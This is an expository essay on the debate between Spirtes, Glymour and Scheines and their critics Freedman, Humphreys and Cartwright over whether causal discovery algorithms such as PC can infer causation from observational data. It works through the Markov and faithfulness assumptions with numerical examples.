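# Clark Glymour's defense of causal discovery against David Freedman and Paul Humphreys

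## The method under dispute and the order of the exchange

Causal discovery is a branch of statistics and computer science that uses algorithms to infer, from a table of data, which variables cause which others. The method is controversial when the data come from surveys, censuses and medical records rather than from experiments in which people are assigned to treatments. The analyst then has only the associations in the data to work from. The dispute is over whether the pattern of associations among three or more variables, together with general assumptions about how causes produce associations, can support causal conclusions. Both sides accept that an association between two variables does not show that one causes the other.

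In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines argued that causal relations can be inferred from statistical data. The three, whom their critics call SGS, worked in the philosophy department of Carnegie Mellon University. They offered search algorithms, proofs that the algorithms give correct answers under stated assumptions, and a computer program, TETRAD, that runs the algorithms.

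David Freedman, a statistician at Berkeley, and Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, replied that SGS had not shown this. In "The Grand Leap", their 1996 review of the book, they granted that the algorithms were computationally impressive but found no real successes. In *From Association to Causation via Regression*, Freedman (1997) added that the algorithms produce causal conclusions only because the user has already made causal assumptions.

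The two sides describe the book differently. Humphreys and Freedman read it as a promise to turn association into causation almost automatically, with no knowledge of the subject required. Scheines, in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, denies wanting to pull "causal rabbits out of a statistical hat" and presents the theory as a study of what follows from various assumptions, more than an endorsement of any of them. Both readings have some basis in the text. The proofs are conditional, as Scheines insists. But the first chapter is titled "Introduction and Advertisement", and Freedman quotes a later passage in which SGS assume that the investigator has measured the right variables, recommend their algorithms, and add, "No extra theory is required."

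### Graphs and assumptions

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, in which following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. One of Scheines's examples has three variables, with arrows from smoking to yellowed fingers and from smoking to lung cancer. The arrows represent claims about intervention. If the graph is right, scrubbing the stains off people's fingers will not change their risk of cancer, while changing how much they smoke, by some means that directly affects nothing else, will change both the stains and the risk. The graph may omit other causes of cancer, such as asbestos, but must include any confounder, meaning a common cause of two variables that produces an association between them. A gene that disposed people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer would be a confounder.

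Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, knowing one of them doesn't help us predict the other. Yellow fingers and lung cancer, for example, are correlated in the general population. But if the graph above is right, yellow fingers don't help predict cancer among people who smoke the same amount.

The causal Markov condition generalizes this. Each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes, provided the graph omits no common causes. For the smoking graph, the condition implies exactly one independence, between stains and cancer given smoking. Harri Kiiveri and Terry Speed proved in 1982 that the condition holds in any linear model in which each variable equals a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an error term, if the error terms are independent of one another. Spirtes later extended the result beyond linear equations.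 These results do not show that real error terms are independent, and Scheines accepts that the condition may be unreasonable in quantum mechanics.

The Markov condition lets an investigator infer independencies from a causal graph. An investigator has to infer the graph from the independencies, so SGS also assume faithfulness, meaning that the only independencies in the population are those the causal graph implies. In *Computation and Causation*, Scheines illustrates a violation with taxes. A higher tax rate raises revenue directly and lowers it by depressing economic activity. Assuming faithfulness excludes the case where these two effects cancel exactly, which would leave the tax rate and revenue with no association even though one causes the other.

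Measured variables are causally sufficient if no common cause of them remains unmeasured. Suppose intelligence influences four test scores, and the data contain the scores but not intelligence. The scores are then not causally sufficient, and they will correlate although none of them causes another. Scheines concedes that the assumption of causal sufficiency "rarely seems reasonable".

Even with all three assumptions, different graphs can imply the same independencies. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. In the simplest case, with two variables, X → Y and X ← Y both imply no independencies, so no test of independence can tell them apart. Critics of causal inference sometimes consider only this case. Scheines answers that a third variable can change this, which is easiest to see by following the algorithm through an example.

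### The PC algorithm on three variables

A search procedure is necessary because the number of possible graphs grows so quickly with the number of variables. By Scheines's count, which allows feedback, there are 64 possible graphs for three variables and more than four sextillion for nine. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, avoids checking them one by one. It starts with a line between every pair of variables, removes lines by testing for independence, and then tries to add arrowheads to the remaining lines. It assumes causal sufficiency.

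Let X, Z and U be independent, normally distributed variables with variance 1, and let Y = X + Z + U, where U is noise. Y then has variance 3. X and Z are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with Y.

The algorithm also needs partial correlations. The partial correlation of X and Z given Y is the correlation that remains once one has subtracted from each whatever Y linearly predicts, and for normal variables a value of zero amounts to conditional independence. Here it comes to

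(0 − 0.58 × 0.58) / (1 − 0.58²) = (−1/3) / (2/3) = −0.5.

So X and Z are independent but become dependent when one conditions on Y. For example, if Y is known to be high and X turns out to be low, then Z is probably high.

Given these correlations and nothing else, PC proceeds as follows.

1. It draws undirected lines between all three pairs: X – Y, Y – Z and X – Z.
2. It tests each pair without conditioning on anything. X and Z have correlation 0, so it deletes the line between them and records that it needed no third variable to separate them. The other two lines stay.
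3. It tests the surviving pairs again, now conditioning on a neighbouring variable. The partial correlation of X and Y given Z is about 0.71, and by symmetry so is that of Z and Y given X. Neither is zero, so both lines stay. With more variables it would go on to condition on two at a time, then three, until it ran out of neighbours.
4. It looks for places where two unconnected variables share a neighbour. X and Z share Y. Since Y was not among the variables that separated X from Z, the algorithm points both arrows at Y and reports X → Y ← Z.

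The last step works by elimination. The arrows on the two lines meeting at Y can be arranged in only four ways. In three of them (X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z), X and Z are associated through Y, and conditioning on Y removes the association. In the example, the correlation between X and Z is 0 before conditioning on Y and −0.5 after. This fits only the fourth arrangement, X → Y ← Z, in which Y is a collider, a common effect of X and Z.

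This argument depends on faithfulness, because the causal Markov condition alone allows seven graphs: the collider, and the six acyclic graphs with arrows between all three pairs, which imply no independence and so fit any data. (Scheines gives the number as nine, apparently by including two triangles whose arrows run in a circle.) Faithfulness excludes the six acyclic graphs with all three arrows because they could produce the zero correlation between X and Z only if influences exactly cancelled or an arrow had zero strength.

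Freedman agrees that the SGS algorithm returns X → Y ← Z from these correlations. He adapted the example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and uses it to argue that the algorithm's answer need not be true. To show this, he constructs a rival theory in which Y causes X and Z and the correlations are the same.

In a chain, X → Y → Z, with Y = X + U and Z = Y + V and all the noise terms again independent with variance 1, the correlations are 0.71 between X and Y, 0.82 between Y and Z, and 0.58 between X and Z. The third is the product of the first two, as it must be in a linear chain, so the partial correlation of X and Z given Y is exactly zero. PC therefore keeps the line between X and Z at step 2 and deletes it at step 3, recording Y as the variable that separated them. At step 4 that record rules out a collider at Y, but PC cannot orient either remaining line because the two chains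 and the fork X ← Y → Z are Markov equivalent. The reversed chain, for example, reproduces every correlation if Y = (2/3)Z plus noise and X = (1/2)Y plus noise, with suitable variances. PC returns X – Y – Z with no arrowheads, which is the correct answer to the question it can address. Outside knowledge may settle the directions. If X came before Y and Y before Z in time, only the original chain is possible.

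These are population values. In a sample, the correlation between X and Z would be near zero but not exactly zero, so PC has to use significance tests to decide which lines to delete. The original proof that the algorithm is correct required both faithfulness and the absence of unmeasured common causes. According to *How to Discover Composition with the PC Algorithm*, later work has weakened or replaced those conditions.

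SGS's other main algorithm, FCI, drops causal sufficiency and returns the set of graphs that remain possible when there may be unmeasured common causes. On the collider example, it supports only the conclusion that Y causes neither X nor Z, which is weaker than PC's. Adding a fourth variable, W, can allow FCI to identify a cause. If W depends on Y but is independent of X and of Z given Y, then under the Markov condition and faithfulness Y must be a cause of W, regardless of what else went unmeasured.

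### From the 1993 book to the 1999 article

Both sides had been working on causal models for years before the exchange. Scheines dates the search program to 1982, when he was Glymour's doctoral student and the two spent long sessions calculating by hand what a given model implied about the correlations, rarely getting the same answer twice. Glymour eventually suggested that Scheines write a program to do the calculations. Freedman at first criticized path models, which are sets of linear equations, one for each dependent variable, drawn as a causal graph. Pearl, on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), recalls that Freedman ridiculed such models relentlessly, notably in a 1987 paper, and that renewed attacks in the 1990s extended to the SGS search program.

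The book appeared in 1993. At a conference at the University of Notre Dame on 15–17 October of that year, Glymour presented the theory and Freedman presented his critique. According to Scheines, many in the audience found the theory hard to understand or assess, so he wrote his informal introduction for the conference volume, McKim and Turner's *Causality in Crisis?* (1997).

Humphreys and Freedman's review came out in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1996. Freedman's much longer critique followed in 1997, but it grew out of the 1993 talk, and the journal that printed it had received it by October 1995. A version also appeared in the conference volume.

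The replies also date from 1997. Two appeared consecutively in the journal that had published the review. Korb and Wallace (1997), who were outside the SGS group, disputed the review in *In search of the philosopher's stone*, and SGS answered it in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search* (1997). A separate "Reply to Freedman" appeared in the Notre Dame volume, and a publication list at Carnegie Mellon University credits it to Spirtes and Scheines, without Glymour. The algorithms described in its abstract on PhilArchive take sample data and, optionally, background knowledge, and return a class of causal models compatible with both, which is much more modest than the method Humphreys and Freedman had described.

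Freedman and Humphreys then responded to both journal replies in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* (1999). This article is a rejoinder to the 1997 SGS reply, though it is easy to cite that reply as a rebuttal of the article. It is unclear whether SGS ever answered the 1999 article directly. Glymour's *Rabbit Hunting* (1999), which starts on the next page of the same special issue of *Synthese*, sets out to answer a different critic, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who had objected to the group's work for a decade. Glymour says in passing that the methods had by then succeeded in biology, economics, educational research, geology and space physics.

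Freedman and Humphreys wrote that the replies had left their position unchanged. They stated it as three verdicts:

- It is "premature at best" to claim a rigorous method that leads from association to causation.
- Nothing follows from the theorems about data sets as small as those that real studies collect.
- The examples that SGS use to illustrate the algorithms point to failure, not success.

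## Whether the algorithms find causation or assume it

The first verdict rests on an objection that would stand even if the software never made a mistake. The arrows that PC draws represent causes only because the user has accepted the causal Markov condition. Freedman therefore describes the causation in the SGS theory as "obtained not by mathematical proof but by mathematical assumption". PC performs the same calculation on the same data whether the arrows in the true graph stand for causes or mere associations, and the arrows it finds stand for whichever of the two those arrows do.

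SGS do not dispute the logic. Scheines separates the Markov condition, which connects diagrams with probabilities mathematically, from the causal Markov condition, which he calls a stronger assumption. A statistician could accept only the mathematics and use the graphs as compact summaries of data. Scheines reports that able statisticians endorse this position in public but admit to causal ambitions over beer. The disagreement is about how strong the extra assumption is and whether anyone has good reason to make it.

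### Selecting people and changing them

Freedman explains what the assumption has to accomplish by contrasting two procedures. An investigator can select the people for whom X = x and average their values of Y, or can intervene to set X to x for some people and then average their values of Y. Survey data give the result of selecting, but predicting a policy's effects requires the result of intervening.

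Freedman's illustration uses invented but realistic figures on cervical cancer. The rate is 100 cases per 100,000 women overall, 200 among women exposed to both herpes and chlamydia, and 80 among women exposed to neither. If the two infections cause the cancer, eradicating them should bring the overall rate down from 100 to 80. If they are only markers for exposure to human papillomavirus, which Freedman gives as the prevailing view among epidemiologists, eradicating them would not change the rate. Both explanations fit the same table of rates, and a bigger sample would not help to choose between them, because Freedman stipulates that the figures describe the whole population. He writes, "If you grant the point, the causal modeling game is largely over."

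That last step is too quick. SGS themselves grant the point. They give the example of an equation relating deaths in car accidents to the weight of the cars, which may fit a population well and still be useless for predicting the effects of a law on car weight. The cancer table also leaves out the variable that matters, papillomavirus. If the investigators had measured it and found that, among women with the same exposure to it, herpes and chlamydia no longer helped to predict cancer, PC would have deleted the lines from the two infections to the cancer. SGS never proposed to draw that conclusion from the table alone, which cannot support it.

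Freedman is more convincing when he explains how analysts come to confuse selecting on a variable with intervening on it. He blames the econometricians' word "exogenous", which has at least three meanings. In the weakest sense, a variable is exogenous if the model does not try to explain it. In a stronger sense, it is independent of the model's error terms. In the strongest sense, selecting on the variable gives the same result as setting it, and only this sense allows predictions about interventions. He complains that analysts assume one of the weaker senses and proceed as if they had established the strongest.

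### A rival theory with the same data

Any set of correlations fits many causal stories. Freedman gives an example with four variables, where every pair has a correlation of 0.75. The correlations can be reproduced exactly by equations in which X comes first and W last, W comes first and X last, or a single unmeasured factor causes all four. This is not much of a problem for SGS, because PC would keep all six lines between the variables and orient none of them.

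A more serious example starts from a pattern that PC does orient, the collider X → Y ← Z that it finds when Y = X + Z + U. In Freedman's second theory, the causation runs the other way. First generate Y, with mean 0 and variance 3. Then generate three independent noise terms V₁, V₂ and V₃, each with variance 1/3, and let

X = Y/3 + V₁ − V₂

Z = Y/3 + V₂ − V₃.

All the variables are normal with mean 0, so their variances and covariances fix the joint distribution, and it is enough to check those.

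- X has variance 3/9 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, and so does Z.
- The covariance of X and Y is 3/3 = 1, and so is that of Z and Y. These are the values in the first theory.
- The covariance of X and Z is 3/9 − 1/3 = 0, so X and Z are again independent.

The two theories agree on everything anyone could learn by observing X, Y and Z, however large the sample. They disagree about interventions:

| Procedure | If X and Z cause Y | If Y causes X and Z |
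|---|---|---|
| Select cases with X = 2 | Y averages 2 | Y averages 2 |
| Set X to 2 | Y averages 2 | Y averages 0 |
| Select cases with Y = 3 | X averages 1 | X averages 1 |
| Set Y to 3 | X averages 0 | X averages 1 |

PC assumes causal sufficiency, which the second theory violates because V₂ is an unmeasured common cause of X and Z. FCI allows for such causes, but it would also be wrong if the second theory were true. Its output for these data implies that Y causes neither X nor Z, while in that theory Y causes both.

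The faithfulness assumption rules out the second theory. In the last covariance above, the 3/9 is the association that Y creates between X and Z by influencing both. The −1/3 comes from V₂, which enters X with a minus sign and Z with a plus sign. The two cancel because V₂ has exactly one ninth of the variance of Y. If V₂ had a variance of 0.3 instead, X and Z would have a correlation of about 0.03. With that correlation in the population, PC and FCI would both keep the line between X and Z and draw no conclusion about its direction.

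Freedman more or less concedes this. After a later, similar example, he remarks that its distribution is "presumably" unfaithful to its causal graph and that similar comments apply to this one. The rival theory is therefore not a counterexample to any SGS theorem, but it does show how much the theorems depend on faithfulness, and that the data do not reveal when faithfulness fails. The distribution of X, Y and Z is faithful to the collider graph, which is the wrong graph under the second theory. SGS regard exact cancellation as too improbable to worry about, but Freedman's point is that someone has to make that judgment about the world.

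### What the axioms leave open

"We advocate no definition of causation," SGS write at the start of the third chapter of their book. They instead list three axioms: the causal Markov condition, faithfulness, and a minimality condition, which requires that deleting any arrow from the graph would break the Markov condition. (Minimality follows from the other two.) "Cause" is a primitive term, like "point" in geometry, and the axioms restrict how the word may be used without defining it. Scheines explains causal claims by what would happen under ideal manipulations, but he admits that this explanation is circular "because to manipulate is to cause". He aims to connect causation with probability and doesn't claim to reduce one to the other. Humphreys and Freedman correctly object in "The Grand Leap" that the methods leave old philosophical questions about the meaning of causation unresolved,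 but SGS had not offered to resolve them.

The algorithm's premises include claims about causation, but that does not discredit its conclusions, since every valid argument has premises strong enough for its conclusion. The axioms are general claims about how causes and probabilities are related, and they do not include any claim that X causes Y or that Y causes X. The algorithm combines them with data to reach particular conclusions that the user may not have expected. Freedman quotes Cartwright's slogan, "No causes in, no causes out", as decisive. Yet he accepts that if the arrows represent causes and the graph can be estimated from data, "then indeed SGS can infer causation from association".

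Randomized experiments need causal premises as well. A researcher who assigns a drug by coin toss assumes that the toss affects recovery only through the drug. SGS argue that experimenters also rely on the Markov condition itself. If we gave it up everywhere, an association between treatment and outcome would never require a causal explanation, and "the central idea of experimental design will vanish". This argument is good against anyone who rejects the condition outright, but weaker as a defence of applying it to a census. The coin toss gives the experimenter a specific reason to think that nothing else links assignment to outcome, and no one has done anything comparable to the variables in a census.

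Freedman does not insist on experiments, either. He thinks the evidence that smoking causes disease is compelling, even though it did not come from experiments that assigned people to smoke. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a gene might dispose people both to smoke and to fall ill. Epidemiologists responded by studying twins, using registries in Sweden, Finland and elsewhere. Freedman judged that the numbers for lung cancer were still small, but that the data on heart disease and total mortality made Fisher's hypothesis untenable. In this case, investigators inferred causation from association by designing a study to test for a particular confounder. Freedman objects that SGS instead rule out confounders with a general assumption about unobserved variables. His position is more defensible than the claim that causes can never be inferred from observational data, and it shifts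 the argument to whether the general assumptions are true.

The title of Korb and Wallace's reply alludes to the philosopher's stone, which alchemists hoped would turn base metal into gold. The abstract of *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* addresses this reply and the one by Spirtes and colleagues together, without naming an argument from either, and ends, "The gap between association and causation has yet to be bridged."

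### Why the Markov condition might be true

The main argument for the causal Markov condition is a result that Kiiveri and Speed proved for linear models and Spirtes extended. The result requires each variable to have its own noise term, independent of the others. In the smoking example, stains on the fingers depend on smoking and one noise term, and lung cancer depends on smoking and another. Among people who smoke the same amount, only the first noise term makes the stains vary and only the second makes cancer vary. Since the noise terms are independent, stains and cancer are independent among these people. In general, once a variable's direct causes are fixed, only its own noise can change it, and that noise is connected only with the variable and its effects.

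The argument depends entirely on the independence of the noise terms. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines describe this independence as partly a substantive assumption, "that statistical dependence is produced by causal connection", and partly a convention that if the noise terms turn out to be associated, the graph must be incomplete and researchers should look for the missing cause.

SGS use this move against nearly every counterexample that philosophers had offered. One concerns a television with an unreliable switch. Even when we know that the switch is on, hearing sound makes a picture more likely, so sound and picture are not independent given the state of the switch. SGS answer that the example omits a variable, whether the circuit is closed. Another example, which they adapt from Wesley Salmon, concerns a cue ball that may send one ball into the left pocket and another into the right. Given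 only that there was a collision, learning that the first ball dropped raises the probability that the second did. SGS reply that "there was a collision" is too coarse a description, and that conditioning on the cue ball's exact momentum would restore independence.

Mixed populations are a harder case. In 1903 the statistician G. Udny Yule imagined a trait that half of fathers and half of sons have, but only a tenth of mothers and a tenth of daughters, with no inheritance within either line. If one pools the two records in equal numbers, 30 percent of the offspring have the trait, but among offspring whose parent has it the figure is 43 percent. SGS say that the missing common cause is sex, which is reasonable for Yule's example. They admit, though, that what separates the subgroups may not be the sort of cause a scientist is looking for. If two test scores correlate among patients with Broca's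 aphasia, a language disorder, the "common cause" may be just a variable recording which kind of brain damage each patient has, rather than a mental capacity. Counting such variables as causes preserves the Markov condition but makes it somewhat less useful, because a researcher who learns that two scores have a hidden common cause may have learned only that the sample mixes different kinds of patients.

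SGS cannot explain one class of cases by proposing a missing variable. Experiments on pairs of particles produced together find correlations that no common cause can explain if influences cannot travel instantly across a distance. SGS accept that the causal Markov condition appears to be false there, but they compare it to classical mechanics, which is also false and is still used to compute orbits. They write that anyone who wants to overturn the condition for ordinary purposes must produce a large-scale system that violates it, and give a strong reason to think that the natural and social systems we care about are like that system.

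### Cartwright's factory

Cartwright took up the challenge with a story about a town that buys a chemical for its sewage plant. On some days the supplier is a firm called Cheap-but-Dirty, whose process is genuinely a matter of chance. It yields the chemical with probability 0.8, and whenever it does, it also emits a pollutant. The factory causes both, and neither causes the other. By the Markov condition, the two should be independent on days when the factory operates, so both should appear with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They actually appear together with probability 0.8. The firm's lawyers can therefore cite the Markov condition to argue that the pollution comes from the sewage plant's use of the chemical, not from the factory.

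The example targets the weakest point in the derivation, the assumption of independent noise. One chance event decides both outcomes, so the noise in the chemical and the noise in the pollutant are not independent. The obvious repair is to add a variable, as SGS did in the television example. If the variable recorded whether the reaction took place on a given day, the chemical and the pollutant would be independent given that variable. Cartwright blocks this repair by stipulating that the story already accounts for all other causes.

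One of Glymour's replies in "Rabbit Hunting" is that the firm's excuse is inconsistent. If using the chemical produced the pollution, the supplier should make no difference, but in the story it does. He is right, so an investigator with records from both suppliers could reject the excuse without giving up the Markov condition. But the reply does not address the 0.8 probability. On the days when Cheap-but-Dirty operates, the chemical and the pollutant are still perfectly correlated, and the Markov condition still requires a link between them that by hypothesis does not exist.

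His main reply is that the factory is "nowhere", and that one could refute special relativity just as easily by imagining an object that accelerates past the speed of light. Cartwright had also argued that nothing in the concept of causation requires the Markov condition to hold in nature. Glymour answers that nothing in the concept of a rabbit rules out opposable thumbs, yet rabbits don't have them, and he considers the Markov condition the same kind of empirical generalization. He grants that there might be an exception somewhere, but says that looking for thumbs would be a very bad way to hunt rabbits.

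Glymour does not guarantee that the condition holds, and his reply seems too easy only to someone who expects a guarantee. He concedes that the condition has no a priori justification and that the book should have limited its argument to systems without feedback. "Genuine counterexamples may exist," he writes, "but they are not ready to hand." His evidence comes from hammers and nails, batteries and light bulbs, household chemicals and computers. People can take these systems apart and rerun them, but they cannot do that in the survey and census studies that Freedman doubts.

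The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended the condition differently, in *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition* (1999), by tying it to intervention. They argued that once the direct causes of X are held fixed, any remaining variation in X must come from influences peculiar to X, which act like small interventions on it. If Y still varies with X, and X is not an effect of Y, then X must be a cause of Y. The argument fails for the factory because the chance event that yields the chemical also yields the pollutant, so it is not an influence peculiar to the chemical. Among days when the factory operates, those with the chemical always have pollution, but adding the chemical from another source would leave the probability of pollution at 0.8. Anyone who accepts Hausman and Woodward's premises must conclude that the story leaves out a variable. But those premises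 amount to assuming that, once the direct causes of X are fixed, selecting cases with a given value of X and setting X to that value give the same probability for Y, which is close to what Freedman said the method had to assume. Cartwright rejected the condition, the premises and the connection between them in a 2002 reply.

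## Whether faithfulness can be relied on in real samples

Someone who accepts the causal Markov condition must still decide whether to assume faithfulness, without which PC could not delete any lines. Freedman and Humphreys's second verdict is that the SGS theorems imply nothing about data sets of realistic size. It concerns what happens when PC deletes lines based on a sample.

### The case for ignoring cancellation

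Suppose X affects Z directly, with coefficient a, and also through Y, with coefficients b and c. X and Z are then uncorrelated only if a = −bc. Coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of satisfying that equation exactly. In a linear model, every independence that the graph does not imply requires an equation of this kind, and the solutions have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible coefficients. SGS concluded that unfaithful cases are negligible.

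Glymour gave the argument a Bayesian form in 1999, while defending the group's earlier work against Cartwright. His example is the Transitional Aid Research Project, a pair of experiments in Texas and Georgia. In each state, researchers chose newly released prisoners at random and paid them monthly for six months through the state unemployment commission. After a year, rearrest rates did not differ between the paid and unpaid groups. The project leaders nonetheless concluded that payments reduce crime. They supposed that the money had discouraged people from working and that unemployment leads to crime. Since rearrests had not risen, they reasoned that the money must also have reduced crime by the same amount. By Glymour's account, nobody had collected data on who was employed. Hans Zeisel, a sociologist on the committee overseeing the experiment, resigned publicly in protest. He thought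 the payments had simply made no difference.

A Bayesian can explain why Zeisel's reading deserves more belief. The Bayesian assigns a probability to each possible graph and then, within each graph, a prior distribution over the coefficients. The graph with no effect implies equal rearrest rates whatever its other coefficients are, while the graph with two opposed effects implies them only if the effects cancel exactly, which has probability zero under a smooth prior. The more precisely the data show the rates to be equal, the more probable the graph with no effect becomes.

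Cartwright had objected that whether unemployment causes crime is an empirical question. Glymour replied that she merely had different priors, and that nobody could conduct an inquiry using those priors. In social experiments, the treated group nearly always differs from the control group in some way besides the intended treatment. If we expected such differences to cancel the treatment's effect, he argued, we could never conclude from a randomized experiment that a treatment has no influence.

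He is right that the project leaders' conclusion had little support. But a randomized comparison measures the net effect of everything the treated group received, and similar rearrest rates are evidence that this net effect was small, whether or not opposing effects cancelled out. An investigator needs faithfulness only for the further claim that cash itself does not affect crime by any route. For that claim, employment records would be better evidence than a prior. Repeating the experiment also helps, because an accidental balance in Texas would probably not recur in Georgia. Pearl similarly suggested, in a comment that Freedman printed, that studies under slightly varying conditions could screen out accidental independencies and leave the structural ones.

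### Measure zero on both sides

Freedman had already answered the measure-zero argument in 1997, in response to the SGS book. Some of his points are minor. He notes that the argument is Bayesian while the SGS methods are not. He also notes that SGS test their methods on computers, which can represent only finitely many numbers, so every simulated model belongs to a set of measure zero.

More seriously, the models SGS hope to find also have measure zero. PC is informative only when the true graph lacks some arrows, and a missing arrow means a coefficient of exactly zero. A smooth prior over all the coefficients of a complete graph would give sparse graphs zero probability. Freedman therefore asks why, given an exact independence, cancellation should be "overwhelmingly less likely than the total absence of such effects".

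The mathematics does not resolve his objection. Glymour's version works because it gives some probability to each graph before considering coefficients, so influences of exactly zero get positive probability and influences that exactly cancel get none. This is often sensible, because most things do not affect most other things, and separate mechanisms cancel exactly only by coincidence or design. But it is an assumption about the world, and it will be more accurate in some fields than in others.

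Freedman makes the same reply when defenders of faithfulness argue from continuity that a slight change in the coefficients turns an unfaithful case into a faithful one. He answers that a slight change in hidden coefficients also turns a sparse graph into a complete one, from which the algorithms can learn almost nothing. He thinks both defenses express a preference about modeling styles, and writes that "taste is no substitute for empirical verification".

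### A hidden cause and 200 cases

Freedman's best argument concerns influences that nearly cancel. He credits the example to the epidemiologist and statistician James Robins and works it out in algebra, but it is easier to follow with numbers.

Let X come before Y and Y before Z. A hidden variable U affects X and Y with coefficient 0.5 each, and Z with coefficient 0.4. Y affects Z with coefficient 0.3, which is the number the investigator wants. X affects Z with coefficient a. All variables are normal with variance 1, so the correlations are:

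- X and Y: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- X and Z: a + (0.3 × 0.25) + (0.5 × 0.4) = a + 0.275
- Y and Z: 0.3 + 0.25a + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5 + 0.25a

X and Z are independent given Y when the correlation between X and Z equals the product of the other two correlations, which happens at a = −0.16. An investigator who assumes faithfulness will then conclude that X has no direct effect on Z and that no hidden variable affects both Y and Z. (If one did, Y would be a collider on a path from X to Z through that variable, so conditioning on Y would make X and Z dependent.) The investigator will therefore take the whole correlation between Y and Z, 0.46, to be the effect of Y on Z, although the true effect is 0.30.

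That case has measure zero, so suppose instead that a = −0.10. Faithfulness now holds, and the partial correlation of X and Z given Y is about 0.07. The correct conclusion from the population correlations is that the size of Y's effect on Z can't be determined, because the same three correlations would arise if neither X nor Y affected Z, and U affected X, Y and Z with coefficients of about 0.30, 0.82 and 0.58.

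A study with 200 cases will usually miss this dependence between X and Z given Y. A test at the 5 percent level detects a partial correlation only if the sample value exceeds about 0.14, which happens here in about 15 percent of samples. In the other 85 percent, the investigator treats X and Z as independent given Y, invokes faithfulness, and wrongly estimates the effect as about 0.48, even though faithfulness holds.

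More data would help, but the amount needed depends on a, which the investigator does not know:

| a | Partial correlation of X and Z given Y | Cases needed to detect it 80% of the time | Effect of Y on Z if the test misses it (true value 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.066 | about 1,800 | 0.48 |
| −0.15 | 0.011 | about 66,000 | 0.46 |
| −0.159 | 0.001 | about 6.6 million | 0.46 |

A method is pointwise consistent if, in every case its assumptions allow, its chance of error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The search above has this property if the significance level also falls at a suitable rate, because some sample size is large enough for each value of a other than −0.16. With a uniformly consistent method, a single sample size also keeps the chance of error below a chosen limit in every allowed case. No sample size does this here, since a can always be closer to −0.16. An investigator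 with a sample of 200, or 200,000, therefore cannot calculate how likely the answer is to be wrong.

In 2003, Robins, the statistician Larry Wasserman, and Scheines and Spirtes, who co-wrote the 1993 book with Glymour, proved that the problem is general. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects Under The k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) describes the result. The Markov and faithfulness assumptions do not allow any uniformly consistent procedure for estimating features of causal structure, even when there are no unmeasured common causes. The theorem excludes procedures that never give an informative answer. Freedman and Humphreys were therefore right about what the theorems in the 1993 book imply about finite samples.

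### How common near-violations are

The 2003 theorem concerns the worst case, and a defender could reply that near-cancellation is rare. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues tested that reply for linear models with normal noise in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2013). They used a stricter assumption, strong faithfulness, which requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero to exceed a threshold λ in absolute value. PC is uniformly consistent if the number of variables stays fixed and λ shrinks no faster than about 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

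The coefficient values that violate this assumption take up volume, because the threshold rules out values near each surface where effects cancel exactly, as well as those on it. A graph with arrows between all three pairs of three variables has six such surfaces. Ten variables have 11,520 correlations and partial correlations among them. PC needs only some of these, but larger and denser graphs still have more surfaces, which also curve more. Uhler and colleagues drew every coefficient uniformly from between −1 and 1 and found that near-violations could take up a surprisingly large share of the space even with ten variables, about two neighbors each, and λ = 0.01. The cutoff of a 5 percent test falls to 0.01 only at about 38,000 cases.

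*Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing* (2012) interprets the remaining volume, with λ near 1/√n, as the prior probability that PC can recover the true graph. According to *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019), the number of variables may have to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size. Doubling the number of variables could then require at least squaring the number of cases.

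Real coefficients are not uniform between −1 and 1, but this is a poor objection from anyone who defends faithfulness on the ground that exact cancellation has measure zero. That defense also relies on volume in coefficient space as a guide to probability, and near-cancellation is common when judged by volume.

Uhler and colleagues point out that the difficulty in their three-variable example disappears if the causal order is known, because the investigator then needs only an ordinary test of each coefficient. But knowing the order does not help with hidden common causes. In Robins's example, the investigator knows the order of X, Y and Z and still gets the wrong answer.

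Recent work has strengthened the original defense without changing this. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij 2024, revised September 2026) extends the measure-zero result from linear normal and discrete models to a much broader family, under regularity conditions. It also proves that the faithful distributions are dense and open among those compatible with a given graph, meaning that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and every faithful distribution is surrounded by a region containing only faithful ones. But that region may be tiny. The example with a = −0.10 is typical in this sense, and 200 cases are still too few for it.

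### Violations that data can reveal

Some systems are designed so that causal effects cancel out. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (2008), give the example of a thermostat. If the thermostat works, the furnace's current state affects the temperature for a while but has no effect on the temperature much later. They concede that a smooth prior makes little sense for such systems, and that the Bayesian argument will not persuade anyone who worries about worst cases.

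Zhang and Spirtes ask which violations of faithfulness can be detected from data. They divide the part of faithfulness that PC uses into two conditions. Adjacency-faithfulness requires that variables joined by an arrow are never independent, no matter which other variables one conditions on. Orientation-faithfulness concerns two unconnected variables, X and Z, that share a neighbor Y. If Y is a collider, no set that separates X from Z may contain Y; otherwise, every such set must contain it. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, given the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness, any failure of orientation-faithfulness is detectable, because some sets that separate X from Z will contain Y and others will not.

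In their simplest case, a dog bites the right hand of a right-handed terrorist who is about to detonate a bomb, so he presses the button with his left hand. The bite affects which hand he uses, and the hand affects the explosion (if he used neither, the bomb would not explode), but the bite makes no difference to whether the bomb explodes. The bite and the explosion are therefore independent whether or not we condition on the hand. No faithful graph of the three variables can produce this combination of dependence and independence.

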